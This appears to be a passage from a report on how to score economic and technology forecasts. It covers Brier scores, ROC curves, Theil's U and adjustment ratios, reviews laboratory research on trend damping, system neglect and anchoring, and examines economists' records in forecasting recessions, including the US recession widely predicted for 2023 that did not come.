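The last two forecasters in the table distinguish risky years equally well, but one gets the best score and the other, who is overconfident, gets the worst. Even using a warning sign associated with a more than fivefold increase in risk improves the Brier score by only 0.014 compared with forecasting the long-run average every year.

Brier scores for rare events look good almost automatically. Lahiri and Yang (2021) illustrate this problem in *Predicting Binary Outcomes* with the probabilities that American professional forecasters attach to a fall in output, which score 0.090 one quarter ahead and 0.127 four quarters ahead. Both scores seem close to perfect on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect. Yet Lahiri and Wang (2012), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies*, found significant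 skill only at short lead times. A Brier score means little until we compare it with the score for always forecasting the event's long-run average frequency.

The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* shows how well a forecaster or an index separates downturn years from normal years, regardless of calibration. To draw it, we choose a threshold, treat every value beyond it as a downturn call, and work out the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. We then repeat this for other thresholds and plot the pairs of rates. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen downturn year looked riskier than a randomly chosen normal year, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For the warning sign above, the area is about 0.70.

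Unlike accuracy, the curve shows the effect of choosing a threshold. A low threshold catches more turns but produces more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, judged that the main problem with leading indicators was false signals, and that missed turns were rare. Professional economists have the opposite problem and seldom predict a recession in advance. Some of the difference between the indicators and the economists' forecasts could come from the threshold, even if both are based on the same information.

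Like the Peirce score, the area under the curve doesn't account for how rare the event is. When 95 per cent of years are normal, an index can rank most of them correctly and get a large area, yet still give mostly false warnings.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, applied probability scores to forecasts of turning points. They studied the composite index of leading indicators, which combines series that tend to turn before the whole economy does. They used a Bayesian formula to update the probability of a turning point whenever a new figure arrived, whereas many people read such an index by a rule of thumb, such as treating three monthly falls in a row as a warning. They scored these probabilities and used the results to judge the index and suggest better ways to construct it.

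### Timing

Suppose a forecaster says that growth will turn down in March, but it turns down in September. Scoring by exact month counts this as two errors, a false alarm in March and a missed turn in September. Most people would rather say the forecast was right but six months early.

A *tolerance window* deals with this by counting a call as a hit if the turn comes within a set time before or after it. The March call is a hit with a window of six months on either side, but a false alarm again with three. The data don't determine the width, so the scorer should choose it before looking at the results.

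The choice of target can affect a score as much as the choice of forecaster. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators*, scored one predictor, the yield spread, in two ways over the eight American recessions from 1962 to 2021. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 for predicting whether the economy would be in recession exactly six months later, and 0.90 for predicting whether a recession would start at any time in the next six months. The gap was smaller at a lead time of twelve months (0.86 against 0.91), and in some individual recessions the exact-date target gave the better result. A published area of 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target was used.

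When we can match a call to a turn, we can also report how many months early or late it was. Averaging these leads and lags can hide errors, because a call six months early and another six months late average to zero. The average absolute error, which ignores the sign, is six months. Missed turns have no lead or lag to include in either average, so a forecaster who calls only the obvious turns will appear to have good timing.

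A forecaster who predicts a downturn every year will eventually be right. If an expansion lasts eight years, one of the eight predictions will fall within a year of the peak, and the forecaster can claim a hit. The scorer has to count the other seven as false alarms.

### The size of the error

An average error in percentage points is hard to judge without a benchmark. Zarnowitz reports that forecasts of American inflation for 1959–67 were wrong by 0.6 percentage points on average. Simply repeating the previous year's inflation rate would have given an error of 0.3 points.

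*Theil's U* builds this comparison into the score. In its usual form it divides the forecaster's errors by those of a no-change forecast:

U = √[ Σ(forecast − actual)² / Σ(latest value − actual)² ]

A value below 1 means that the forecaster beat the no-change forecast. Spiwoks, Scheier and Hein (2011), in *On Assessing Economic Forecasts*, used absolute errors instead of squared errors so that a few very large errors would not dominate. The *mean absolute scaled error* is similar, but it divides by the average absolute period-to-period change in the data from before the forecasts began, so a sudden jump during the forecast period can't make the benchmark look worse.

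For a growing technology, a no-change forecast can be far too easy to beat. In the example at the start of the report, the forecaster who expected constant additions predicted a total of 156 after three years. If the old growth continues, the total will be 243, so this forecast is 87 units too low. A forecast that the total would stay at 72 is 171 too low, so U is 87/171, or 0.51. If we score yearly additions instead, the constant-additions forecast is the no-change forecast, and U is exactly 1. Trend extrapolation would have no error on either measure, so it is the harder benchmark to beat when growth continues, although a no-change forecast is harder to beat when growth stops.

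Ordinary error measures also penalise overestimates of growth more than proportionally equal underestimates. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their errors are 50 and 100 units. Percentage errors have the same problem, because a positive forecast can never be more than 100 per cent too low but can be any amount too high. Both measures therefore favour cautious forecasts. The natural logarithm of forecast divided by actual gives errors of equal size, −0.69 and +0.69.

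We can also convert such an error into years early or late by dividing it by the logarithmic growth rate. When a quantity grows by 40 per cent a year, a forecast that is too low by a factor of two is about two years behind. At 5 per cent a year, the same forecast is about 14 years behind. This conversion makes forecasts for fast and slow technologies easier to compare, and it suits forecasts that name a date for a milestone. The method fails when growth has stopped, because the quantity may never reach the forecast value. If a milestone is overdue but still hasn't happened, we know only the minimum error.

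### Tests for staying near the present

The most direct test is the *adjustment ratio*, the forecast change divided by the actual change, with both measured from the value known at the time of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecaster got the change right, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means they predicted too little change. A ratio of 0 means they predicted no change, and a negative ratio means they predicted change in the wrong direction.

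The ratio depends on what we measure. For the constant-additions forecast above, it is 0.49 on the total (84 units forecast against 171 actual), 0.64 on the logarithm of the total, and 0 on yearly additions. The ratio is also unstable when the actual change is small. If a series moves by 0.1 and the forecaster expected 2, the ratio is 20, and one such case can dominate an average. Dividing the sum of the forecast changes by the sum of the actual changes is safer, as is reporting the median ratio.

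Andres and Spiwoks (1999), in *Prognosequalitätsmatrix / Forecast Quality Matrix*, introduced a different test, for a whole series of forecasts with the same lead time. It asks whether the forecasts match the future better than they match the present:

coefficient = R²(forecasts, values at the target dates) / R²(forecasts, values at the issue dates)

One coefficient compares two values of R², the squared correlation between two series. It divides the R² between the forecasts and the values they were meant to predict by the R² between the forecasts and the values at the time of issue. A coefficient below 1 means that the forecasts followed the values at issue more closely, which Spiwoks and colleagues call *topically oriented trend adjustment*. They report it in 98.5 per cent of about 1,200 series of interest-rate forecasts and in 10 of the 72 series of economic forecasts they tested.

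This is a good way to detect forecasts that stay close to current values, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters made a mistake. The best forecast of a random walk is its current value, so even a forecaster who makes no mistakes will have a coefficient below 1. This could explain much of the result for interest rates, which are hard to predict.

The coefficient can also miss an obvious case. Suppose a technology grows by 40 per cent every year, and a forecaster always predicts that next year's total will equal this year's. Each future value is 1.4 times the present one, so the forecasts correlate perfectly with both, and the coefficient is 1. Every forecast is far too low, but correlation does not measure that error. The test therefore suits growth rates better than the level of something that keeps growing.

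A third test uses the way forecasters revise their forecasts. Suppose they forecast inflation for a given quarter, then forecast it again three months later. If they took full account of the news in between, the size of the revision should not help anyone predict the remaining error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test this with the regression

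actual − new forecast = c + β·(new forecast − old forecast) + noise

A positive slope β means that forecasters revised too little, so after an upward revision the new forecast still tends to be too low. A slope of zero means that they responded to the news properly, and a negative slope means that they overreacted. The constant c measures steady bias. A forecaster who is too low by the same amount every year will have a nonzero c and a slope of zero.

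Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive the slope from two models in which forecasters behave rationally but have limited information. In one of them, a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new each period and keep their old forecasts, while the rest switch to the best forecast available. The average forecast then closes only a share 1 − λ of the gap between the old forecast and the best one, and a share λ remains. The remaining gap is λ/(1 − λ) times the revision, and this is the slope:

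β = λ / (1 − λ)

In the other model, everyone updates all the time, but the data are noisy. Each forecaster gives new information weight G and the old forecast weight 1 − G, so the slope is (1 − G)/G.

For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the estimated slope was 1.23 (standard error 0.50). After the average forecast had risen by 1 percentage point, it was typically still 1.23 points too low. In the first model, this slope implies that λ is 0.55 and that forecasters update about every six to seven months. In the second, it implies that they give new information less than half the weight in their forecasts.

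We cannot tell from the slope why revisions are too small. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who knows the best forecast but dislikes changing a published number produces the same pattern. Someone anchored on their own previous forecast would too. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider reputation an unlikely explanation because they found similar results for consumers and for expectations inferred from financial markets, where nobody has a published forecast to defend. That is reasonable evidence against reputation, but it does not rule out anchoring, because consumers can be anchored as easily as anyone else.

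The result also depends on whose forecasts go into the regression. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) ran it on individual forecasters as well as on the average, and found that individuals typically overreacted to their own news while the average underreacted. Both can be true if each forecaster sees a different piece of news, because the average can then move too little even though everyone overreacts to their own piece. A slow-moving average is therefore weak evidence about how any one forecaster thinks.

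### What can distort a score

Turning points are rare, and collecting data more often does not add more of them. Lahiri and Yang's comparison of the two recession targets used 15,818 daily observations, but these covered only eight recessions. Zarnowitz warned that many forecasters have short records with isolated hits or misses that could be largely due to chance.

The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, announces a turning point many months after it happens. Someone testing a forecasting method on past data can therefore easily fit it to recessions that nobody had confirmed at the time of the forecast. The problem is worse for bends in a technology's growth, because no official body dates them and the dates can move as new data arrive. If an analyst locates a bend using ten more years of data than the forecasters had, part of their apparent failure to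 predict it may come from the analyst's method.

A forecast's score can depend on which version of the data it is compared with, because statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for years. If an agency first reports that output fell by 0.1 per cent and later changes this to a rise of 0.2 per cent, a forecast of slow growth missed a recession on the first figure but was roughly right on the second. Zarnowitz compared annual forecasts with the first official estimates, while Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the figures available a year after the target date. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) takes its predictors from a real-time dataset, which preserves the figures as they stood at each date, because later revisions can distort both the forecasts and their evaluation.

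The benchmark forecast repeats the previous year's growth, but a forecaster in January doesn't yet have reliable figures for that year, which appear only around March. Spiwoks and colleagues therefore scored forecasts from April as well as January.

**Scenarios scored as forecasts.** A scenario can miss the outcome by a wide margin because its assumptions failed, even if the model was good. Rerunning the model with the true inputs is one way to check, because it shows how much of the error remains. If nobody can do that, we can still score the scenario as a forecast because readers used it as one, but the score then measures how well it served them and gives little evidence of the modellers' skill. A high and a low scenario don't form a probability range unless the modellers attached a probability to them.

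Choosing cases because their growth was surprising can make forecasters look too cautious even when every forecast was as good as possible. Suppose ten technologies are each equally likely to stay flat or grow by 10 per cent, and five of them grow. The best forecast for each is 5 per cent growth. Across all ten, the forecast changes and the actual changes both total 50 percentage points, so the adjustment ratio is 1. Among only the five that grew, the forecast changes total 25 points and the actual changes 50, so the ratio is 0.5. The lower ratio comes from selecting cases by their outcomes, which the forecasters couldn't have known, and not from anchoring.

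A low adjustment ratio in a collection of famous underestimates does not prove anchoring. A fairer sample would include every forecast an organisation issued over a given period, including those for technologies that disappointed.

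## Laboratory experiments on judging trends

In a typical laboratory experiment on trends, participants see a graph of artificial past values, perhaps described as a company's sales, and mark where they expect the next few values to be. The experimenter then compares these marks with the continuation of the underlying trend.

People generally damp trends in this task. In experiments by Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), forecasts lay below rising trend lines and above falling ones. Eggleton (1982) found that people damp more when the data are noisier. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, point out that participants in such studies typically forecast a mixture of rising and falling series, which could affect the results. They also quote Lawrence and Makridakis's remark that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

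### Exponential growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave an early demonstration of it in 1975.

The bias can arise without any attachment to the latest value if a forecaster expects growth to continue by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. In the example at the start of the report, a country installed 10, 14, 20 and 28 units in successive years. Someone who repeats the latest increase of 8 will forecast 36, 44 and 52 for the next three years, whereas growth of 40 per cent gives about 39, 55 and 77. The adjustment ratio is 0.71 in the first year, 0.49 in the third and only 0.10 in the tenth, when the straight line reaches 108 and the exponential about 810.

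Experience may reduce the bias. Harvey and Reimers describe a study in which Keren (1983) showed people in Canada and Israel a table of food prices that had risen exponentially over four years. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis' forecasts fell short by much less. Keren attributed this to their experience of higher inflation. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

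### Three explanations for damping

Harvey and Reimers set out to test three explanations for trend damping. We can write all three as a weighted average, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

forecast trend = w · (trend in the data) + (1 − w) · (trend the person expects)

The explanations differ in where the expected trend comes from:

- **Under-adjustment.** People start from the last value and allow for only part of the trend. The expected trend is zero.
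- **Context.** People lean towards the average of the trends they have met during the experiment.
- **Adaptation.** People lean towards the trends they have met in life, where growth often starts fast and later slows.

Under-adjustment can only make a forecast too flat. If context or adaptation causes the flattening, people should also exaggerate any trend that is flatter than they expect. Harvey and Reimers call this *anti-damping* and looked for it in three online experiments.

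### What Harvey and Reimers found

In the first experiment, each participant made 20 sets of forecasts. Each time they saw 50 noisy values and forecast the next eight, then saw the true values and a score. Harvey and Reimers analysed the results of 662 people. The curves followed the formula

y = 50 + 300 · (x/50)ᵏ

where y is the height on the screen in pixels and x is the time. The curve flattens if k is below 1, is straight if k is 1, and accelerates if k is above 1. One group saw values of k from 0.2 to 2, and the other saw values from 1.25 to 2.25. Both groups saw the curves with k equal to 1.5 and 2.

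Participants damped most of the steeper curves, but they exaggerated the flattening ones. The group with steeper curves even exaggerated its gentlest curve (k = 1.25) when there was little noise. This group gave higher forecasts than the other group for the two curves that both saw. Under-adjustment from the last value doesn't explain why people would overshoot a rising trend, or why other series they had seen would affect their forecasts.

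The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants, with bonuses for accuracy, in case the earlier volunteers had not tried very hard. The 243 people in the analysis saw either a gentle or a steep set of five lines. These are the average slopes they forecast for the noisier series, in pixels per period:

| True slope | Forecast by the gentle-set group | Forecast by the steep-set group |
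|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | |
| 1.4 | 1.87 | |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | |
| 3.0 | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | 4.89 |

The average slope was 2.2 in the gentle set and 4.6 in the steep set, and people were fairly accurate at those values. In each set, they forecast too much growth for the flattest lines and too little for the steepest. For the line with a slope of 3.0, the group that saw the gentle set forecast too little growth, and the group that saw the steep set forecast too much.

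These figures imply a weight w of about 0.6 for the gentle set and 0.4 for the steep set. With less noise, it was about 0.75 for both. Giving some weight to the average is sensible when the data are noisy, but the participants were far more cautious than the data required. A statistician who fitted a straight line to 50 points with this much noise would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.1. The slopes within each set had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the best weight would be

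w = 1.1² / (1.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

People estimate a trend less precisely by eye than a statistician does by fitting a line. But a weight of 0.6 would be the best choice only if their standard error were about 0.9, nine times the statistician's.

In the third experiment, Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 965 people. Each person forecast only one series, so no earlier series could influence them. Participants still damped straight and accelerating trends, so the mixture of trends in an experiment cannot be the only cause of damping. They also slightly exaggerated the flattening trend. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the rates of growth and decline they usually meet, and that the trends they see during an experiment also influence their forecasts.

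This conclusion depends heavily on the exaggeration in the third experiment. Without it, under-adjustment and context could together explain all the results. People would damp a single series because they adjusted too little from its last value, and exaggerate some trends in the first two experiments because they had seen steeper ones. But that exaggeration was not statistically significant when Harvey and Reimers kept all 450 participants who saw a flattening trend, or when they removed only the most extreme forecasts. It became significant only with stricter exclusions. The damping of the other trends did not depend on the exclusions.

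Even if the exaggeration is real, it may simply come from people extending the curve in a straight line. Harvey and Reimers found little evidence that people's average forecasts curved. A straight line that continued the flattening curve's average slope over the last 20 periods would rise 11.7 pixels over the next eight, while the true curve would rise 9.0. So someone who drew a straight line could exaggerate the trend without any expectation about how growth behaves in nature.

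The adaptation account is also hard to refute, because nobody has separately measured what trend people regard as normal. How steep a line looks depends on the scale of the graph, so it is unclear how experience of, for example, 5 per cent growth would make one slope look typical. The account is plausible, and Keren's comparison gives it some support, but these experiments do not establish it as firmly as Harvey and Reimers suggest.

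The labels on the graphs also affected the forecasts. Harvey and Reimers labelled some graphs as profits and others as losses, and people forecast higher values for profits, whether the trend was rising or falling. The participants may have been optimistic, or they may have expected managers to act against bad trends. The difference was only about 2.5 pixels on average, but it grew as people forecast further ahead.

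### Noticing that something has changed

In all these experiments the trend continued. A forecaster of turning points also has to judge whether a surprising new figure is noise or the start of a real change. The answer depends on how reliable the figures are and how often changes occur.

*System neglect* is the tendency to respond mainly to the latest figure and too little to these two features of the system that produced it. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested for it using coloured balls. A computer drew balls from an urn that was mostly red, but before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn that was mostly blue. Participants knew the mixture in each urn and the chance of a switch. If that chance is q, and a blue ball is d times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, then after a single blue ball

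odds that the switch has happened = d · q / (1 − q)

In the most stable and noisiest setting, the urns were 60 and 40 per cent red and q was 2.5 per cent, so a first blue ball meant a 4 per cent chance that a switch had occurred. In the least stable and most precise setting, the urns were 90 and 10 per cent red and q was 20 per cent, so a first blue ball meant a 69 per cent chance.

In one of their experiments, 50 students predicted the colour of each next ball. They should have started predicting blue when the blue urn became the more likely source. In the stable, noisy setting, they started when the chance that the urn had switched was only 11 per cent on average. In the unstable, precise setting, they waited until it was 90 per cent. The same habits can therefore lead people to raise false alarms in one setting and be slow to recognise a real change in another.

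Massey and Wu also asked 40 students for the probability that the switch had happened. System neglect appeared again, but participants changed their probabilities too little in 11 of the 12 settings. In the colour-prediction experiment, people changed their predictions 42 per cent more often overall than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities may start from their previous number and adjust it too slowly, whereas a choice between two colours doesn't allow small adjustments. If they are right, the same forecaster could seem to react too little when giving probabilities and too much when making yes-or-no calls. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the feedback participants received.

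Random mistakes could also explain the apparent underreaction, because people can err only downwards when the right answer is close to 100 per cent. In a further experiment, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the right answer was about 40, 50 or 60 per cent in every setting. Of the 32 participants, 29 still showed at least some system neglect. Practice helped only a little. In the experiment with 40 students, system neglect was most pronounced in the first few trials but persisted to the end.

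Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern in forecasts from time series. Their demand figures combined temporary shocks, which disappear by the next period, with permanent shocks, which change the level for good. The best forecast moves part of the way towards each new figure:

new forecast = old forecast + α · (latest demand − old forecast)

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

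W is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones. If there are no permanent shocks, α is 0 and the forecaster should ignore the latest error. If the permanent shocks have four times the standard deviation of the temporary ones, W is 16 and α is 0.94.

*Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) lists the original participants' weights as 0.39 in the stable setting and 0.70 in the unstable one. If the old forecast was 500 and demand turned out to be 540, these weights would move the forecast to about 516 in the stable setting, where it should stay at 500, and to 528 in the unstable one, where it should rise to about 538. Katok and Hyndman's team repeated both settings with 274 students at two universities. The students' weights were 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable setting and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one.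 These were somewhat closer to the ideal, but still too high in the stable setting and too low in the unstable one.

Kremer and colleagues found that these errors reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones. The overreaction that Afrouzi and colleagues found in quickly fading series fits this pattern. System neglect would lead technology forecasters to raise false alarms when a steady trend has noisy data, and to miss turns when changes are frequent and the data are clear. But Massey and Wu told their participants the chance of a switch, while forecasters rarely know how often a technology's growth changes pace.

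### The dispute over anchoring

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. In the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two answers, anchoring disappeared. They recommend abandoning this version of the model but still think some theory of adjustment will prove useful. Their studies concerned anchoring in general, so they do not settle what happens when people continue a series, but they make it harder to treat early stopping as an established process.

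It is also uncertain which value people start from when they forecast. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) showed 1,620 people a series of average monthly salaries covering about four years. Some saw the whole series at once, while others clicked through it month by month. Those who clicked through it stayed closer to recent values, which improved their forecasts of the next month but not their estimates of the overall average. Kusev and colleagues think that people who see the whole series at once start from something closer to its average.

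This may not mean that someone who follows a technology as it grows will forecast better than someone who first sees it on a finished chart, because participants forecast only one month ahead. The salaries in the rising series reached about £4,000 and grew by about £21 a month, so repeating the latest value would have been wrong by only about half a per cent. Staying close to the latest value works well in that test but would work poorly for a forecast ten years ahead.

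The design of a graph also affects forecasts. Reimers and Harvey (2022), in *Bars, lines and points*, gave people identical data in different formats and found that bar charts produced lower forecasts than lines or points, for both rising and falling trends. Greater damping alone cannot explain this, because it would have raised the forecasts for falling trends. People damped trends in every format, so the choice of graph does not cause damping, although bars made the shortfall worse when a series was rising.

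One possible reason was that the shaded area drew attention to lower values, which then acted as anchors. But when Reimers and Harvey varied the shading, they found no consistent effect on the level of forecasts. Tables may lead to worse forecasts than any graph. In an earlier study that they review, people grossly underestimated trends presented as tables, possibly because they anchored on the existing numbers.

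Numbers that a series has not yet reached can also influence a forecast. Critcher and Rosenzweig, in *Attractors*, found that people forecast larger changes in air fares, petrol prices and share prices when the next prominent number in the direction of change was further away. For example, someone who expects a share price to fall from $247.10 may forecast a larger fall if the next axis label is $200 instead of $240. They treat the latest value as the anchor and did not test whether people adjust too little from it, but their results show that the size of the adjustment can depend on an arbitrary feature of the chart.

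These experiments provide much stronger evidence that damping occurs than for any one cause of it. The latest value clearly can influence a forecast, but so can recent experience and how the data are presented. No one has shown that the general pattern occurs because people adjust from the latest value and stop too early.

### How far this applies to experts

Participants in these experiments damped trends even though they had no forecasting model to rely on and no professional reputation to protect. Damping can therefore occur without either, though both may still affect experts' forecasts.

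Laboratory experiments may also make damping look worse than it is. Harvey and Reimers told participants in their third experiment that the trends were "based on real trends seen in business forecasting", then scored them against a formula whose trend never faded. Real trends often fade, as the success of damped-trend forecasts suggests. Participants who drew on experience of such trends might therefore have made good forecasts for a real company, even though they were wrong about the artificial series.

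Knowledge of the subject can push forecasts in the other direction. Reimers and Harvey cite a study by Fildes and colleagues (2009) of 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust the output of a statistical model. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often in the wrong direction. The staff tended to be too optimistic. An expert's knowledge of a product, or hopes for it, may therefore matter more than the general tendency to damp trends.

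Lead times also differ greatly. Harvey and Reimers' participants saw 50 past values and forecast only eight more, while a technology forecaster may have 15 yearly figures and need to look 20 years ahead. Since damping errors grow with lead time, they could be much larger in such forecasts, but we cannot estimate how large from the experiments.

Harvey and Reimers left open whether people apply what they have learned about trends in one subject to another. They proposed a test in which people would first see steep or shallow trends, then forecast a series about either the same subject or a different one. If expectations carry over between subjects, an analyst who turns to solar power after decades of forecasting slow-growing power stations may forecast too little growth, even without anchoring on the latest figure.

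## Economists' forecasts of recessions

An and colleagues compared private and official forecasts for 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts are the averages that Consensus Economics publishes. The official ones come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which issues forecasts every April and October. The researchers counted a recession as predicted if the average forecast of growth for the year was below zero.

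This yearly definition misses some recessions, such as the American one of 2001, because output did not fall over that year as a whole. But the choice of definition seems not to matter much, since Ahir and Loungani (2014) report in *There will be growth in the spring* that a more precise definition based on quarterly figures gives the same result.

### The record in 63 countries

These are the results for the private forecasts. The Peirce score (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) follows from An and colleagues' counts.

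| Forecast made in | Recessions called, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Peirce score | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 0.03 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 0.08 | 4.82 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 0.53 | 2.01 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.74 | 0.41 points |

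Most of the improvement comes between October and the following April. By April, nearly every country has a settled estimate of the previous year's output, so forecasters can see whether the economy was already weakening when the year began. Much of the apparent forecasting skill in the lower half of the table is probably just recognition of a downturn in progress.

In January of the year before a recession, the average growth forecast for the recession year is about the same as for any other year, around 3 per cent in advanced economies and 4.5 per cent in emerging ones. The monthly forecasts start to fall below normal around the middle of the year before the recession, then come down in small steps and reach roughly the right figure by December of the recession year. For the United States in 2009, forecasters predicted about 3 per cent growth in January 2008 and took the full two years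 to lower that to a contraction of about 3 per cent.

An and colleagues conclude that forecasters generally know a recession year will be different but badly underestimate how different. Forecasters lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases between April and October of the year before the recession, but those cuts closed only 18 per cent of the average gap between the April forecast and the outcome. By April of the recession year they had closed 66 per cent of the gap, and by October 93 per cent.

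The last column of the table covers only years that turned out badly, so it does not measure bias. The false-alarm column is a useful check because it covers all the other years.

Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, so the total counts a single worldwide surprise dozens of times. Ahir and Loungani, who count 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, found that forecasters had predicted none of them by September of the year before. That surprise does not explain the poor record, because the earlier results were even worse. Of the 70 recessions before 2008, private forecasters had predicted none by April of the year before and one by October.

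After the crisis, forecasters became more willing to predict downturns. By September 2009 they expected output to fall in eight countries in 2010, and they were right about three. The recessions of 2011 and 2012 again largely surprised them.

The IMF did no better than the private forecasters, missing 147, 136, 72 and 40 recessions at the four dates, very close to their totals. The correlation between the two sets of errors was above 0.9. Private forecasts made in October of the year before were more accurate than the IMF's for 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant for only 14.

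### Recoveries and the return to normal

Economists seem much better at predicting the end of a recession than its start. Loungani and Trehan's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (2002), a San Francisco Fed letter, compares forecasts of both in 26 industrialised countries. In April of the year before a recession, the average growth forecast was 3.5 percentage points too high. In April of the year before a recovery, it was only 0.1 points too high (2.1 per cent forecast, 2 per cent actual).

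Forecasters could get this result without being able to foresee a recovery. In 1991, with the American economy in recession, they predicted growth of about 2.5 per cent for 1992, and they barely changed that forecast all year. The economy recovered, so the error was small. British forecasters also assumed in 1991 that a recovery would come, but the recession there continued into 1992, and they did not recognise this until the middle of that year. Loungani and Trehan found similar errors in other recessions that lasted more than a year, though they had few to examine.

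In both countries the forecasters assumed that next year would be normal. That assumption is usually right during a recession, because most recessions in industrialised countries have lasted less than a year, but it is always wrong just before one. It could therefore explain why forecasters predicted recoveries well and recessions badly.

This habit is different from copying the latest figure, which in 1991 would have meant predicting another year of decline. Interest-rate forecasters do seem to stay near the latest figure. On Andres and Spiwoks's test, nearly all the series of interest-rate forecasts showed this pattern, but few of the series of economic forecasts did. The difference makes sense if growth tends to return to its average and interest rates mostly wander. Both groups would then be staying close to a reasonable guess, which is the long-run average for growth and today's value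 for interest rates.

### A one-variable model against the professionals

The Philadelphia Fed runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for the probability that American output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Rudebusch and Williams (2009) compared these probabilities with those from a model that uses only the yield spread. It is a *probit* model, which has the form

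P(recession) = Φ(a + b · spread)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The values of a and b are estimated from past data, and b is negative because recessions have tended to follow periods when short-term rates were near or above long-term rates. With made-up values of −0.5 for a and −0.7 for b, a spread of 2 points gives a 3 per cent chance of a recession, a spread of zero gives 31 per cent, and a spread of −1 gives 58 per cent.

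Rudebusch and Williams found that the model predicted recessions better than the survey did. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the comparison with the 2007–09 recession included. They also varied the period covered and the measure of actual output, and the finding held each time.

Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the evaluation to the end of 2023 and found that the yield spread predicted recessions relatively well at the survey's longer lead times. This fits Lahiri and Wang's finding that the professionals have significant skill only at short lead times. An economist judging the current quarter can use recent figures for jobs, sales and production, which the yield-spread model doesn't use, but those figures are much less informative about a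 quarter a year away.

The result suggests that recessions are somewhat predictable, because the spread was public and the professionals could have used it. Lahiri and Yang think the professionals ignored it because it had given many false alarms. It gave another false alarm the next time it stayed negative for long.

### The recession that did not come

In late 2022, many American economists predicted a recession. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation, and these economists expected this to cause high unemployment, as it had in the 1970s. According to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023), Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 100 per cent in October 2022. Fortune (2023) puts the consensus probability at 65 per cent for most of 2023.

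Some forecasters postponed the recession they had predicted before they stopped predicting one. *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast* (Rugaber, 2023) described a February survey of 48 business economists in which 58 per cent expected a recession, but later than they had previously predicted. By December, Fortune's *Wide-ranging survey of 38 business economists* (2023) reported that more than three in four no longer expected one. Output grew by 2.9 per cent in 2023 and 2.8 per cent in 2024 (University of Arizona, 2026).

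The forecasts in the professional survey were more moderate. The table combines the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) and *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). Growth is at an annual rate.

| Quarter of 2023 | Chance of a fall in output, late 2022 survey | Chance of a fall in output, early 2023 survey | Median growth forecast, late 2022 survey |
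|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47.2% | 40.4% | 0.2% |
| Second | 49.4% | 42.4% | 0.2% |
| Third | 46.1% | 44.9% | 0.9% |
| Fourth | 43.5% | 40.6% | 2.1% |

The median forecast stayed above zero in every quarter and was 0.7 per cent for 2023 as a whole. Under An and colleagues' definition, this survey did not predict a recession. Their table would count one of the best-known false alarms in recent economics as a correct forecast of growth, even though the forecast was more than two percentage points too low. Their count of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of how often economists warn of a serious risk of recession.

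Output grew in all four quarters, so the late 2022 probabilities have a Brier score of 0.22. A constant forecast of 15 per cent would have scored 0.02. This is only one episode, and the absence of a recession is weak evidence against a forecast of 47 per cent, though it does show that a forecast of 100 per cent was wrong.

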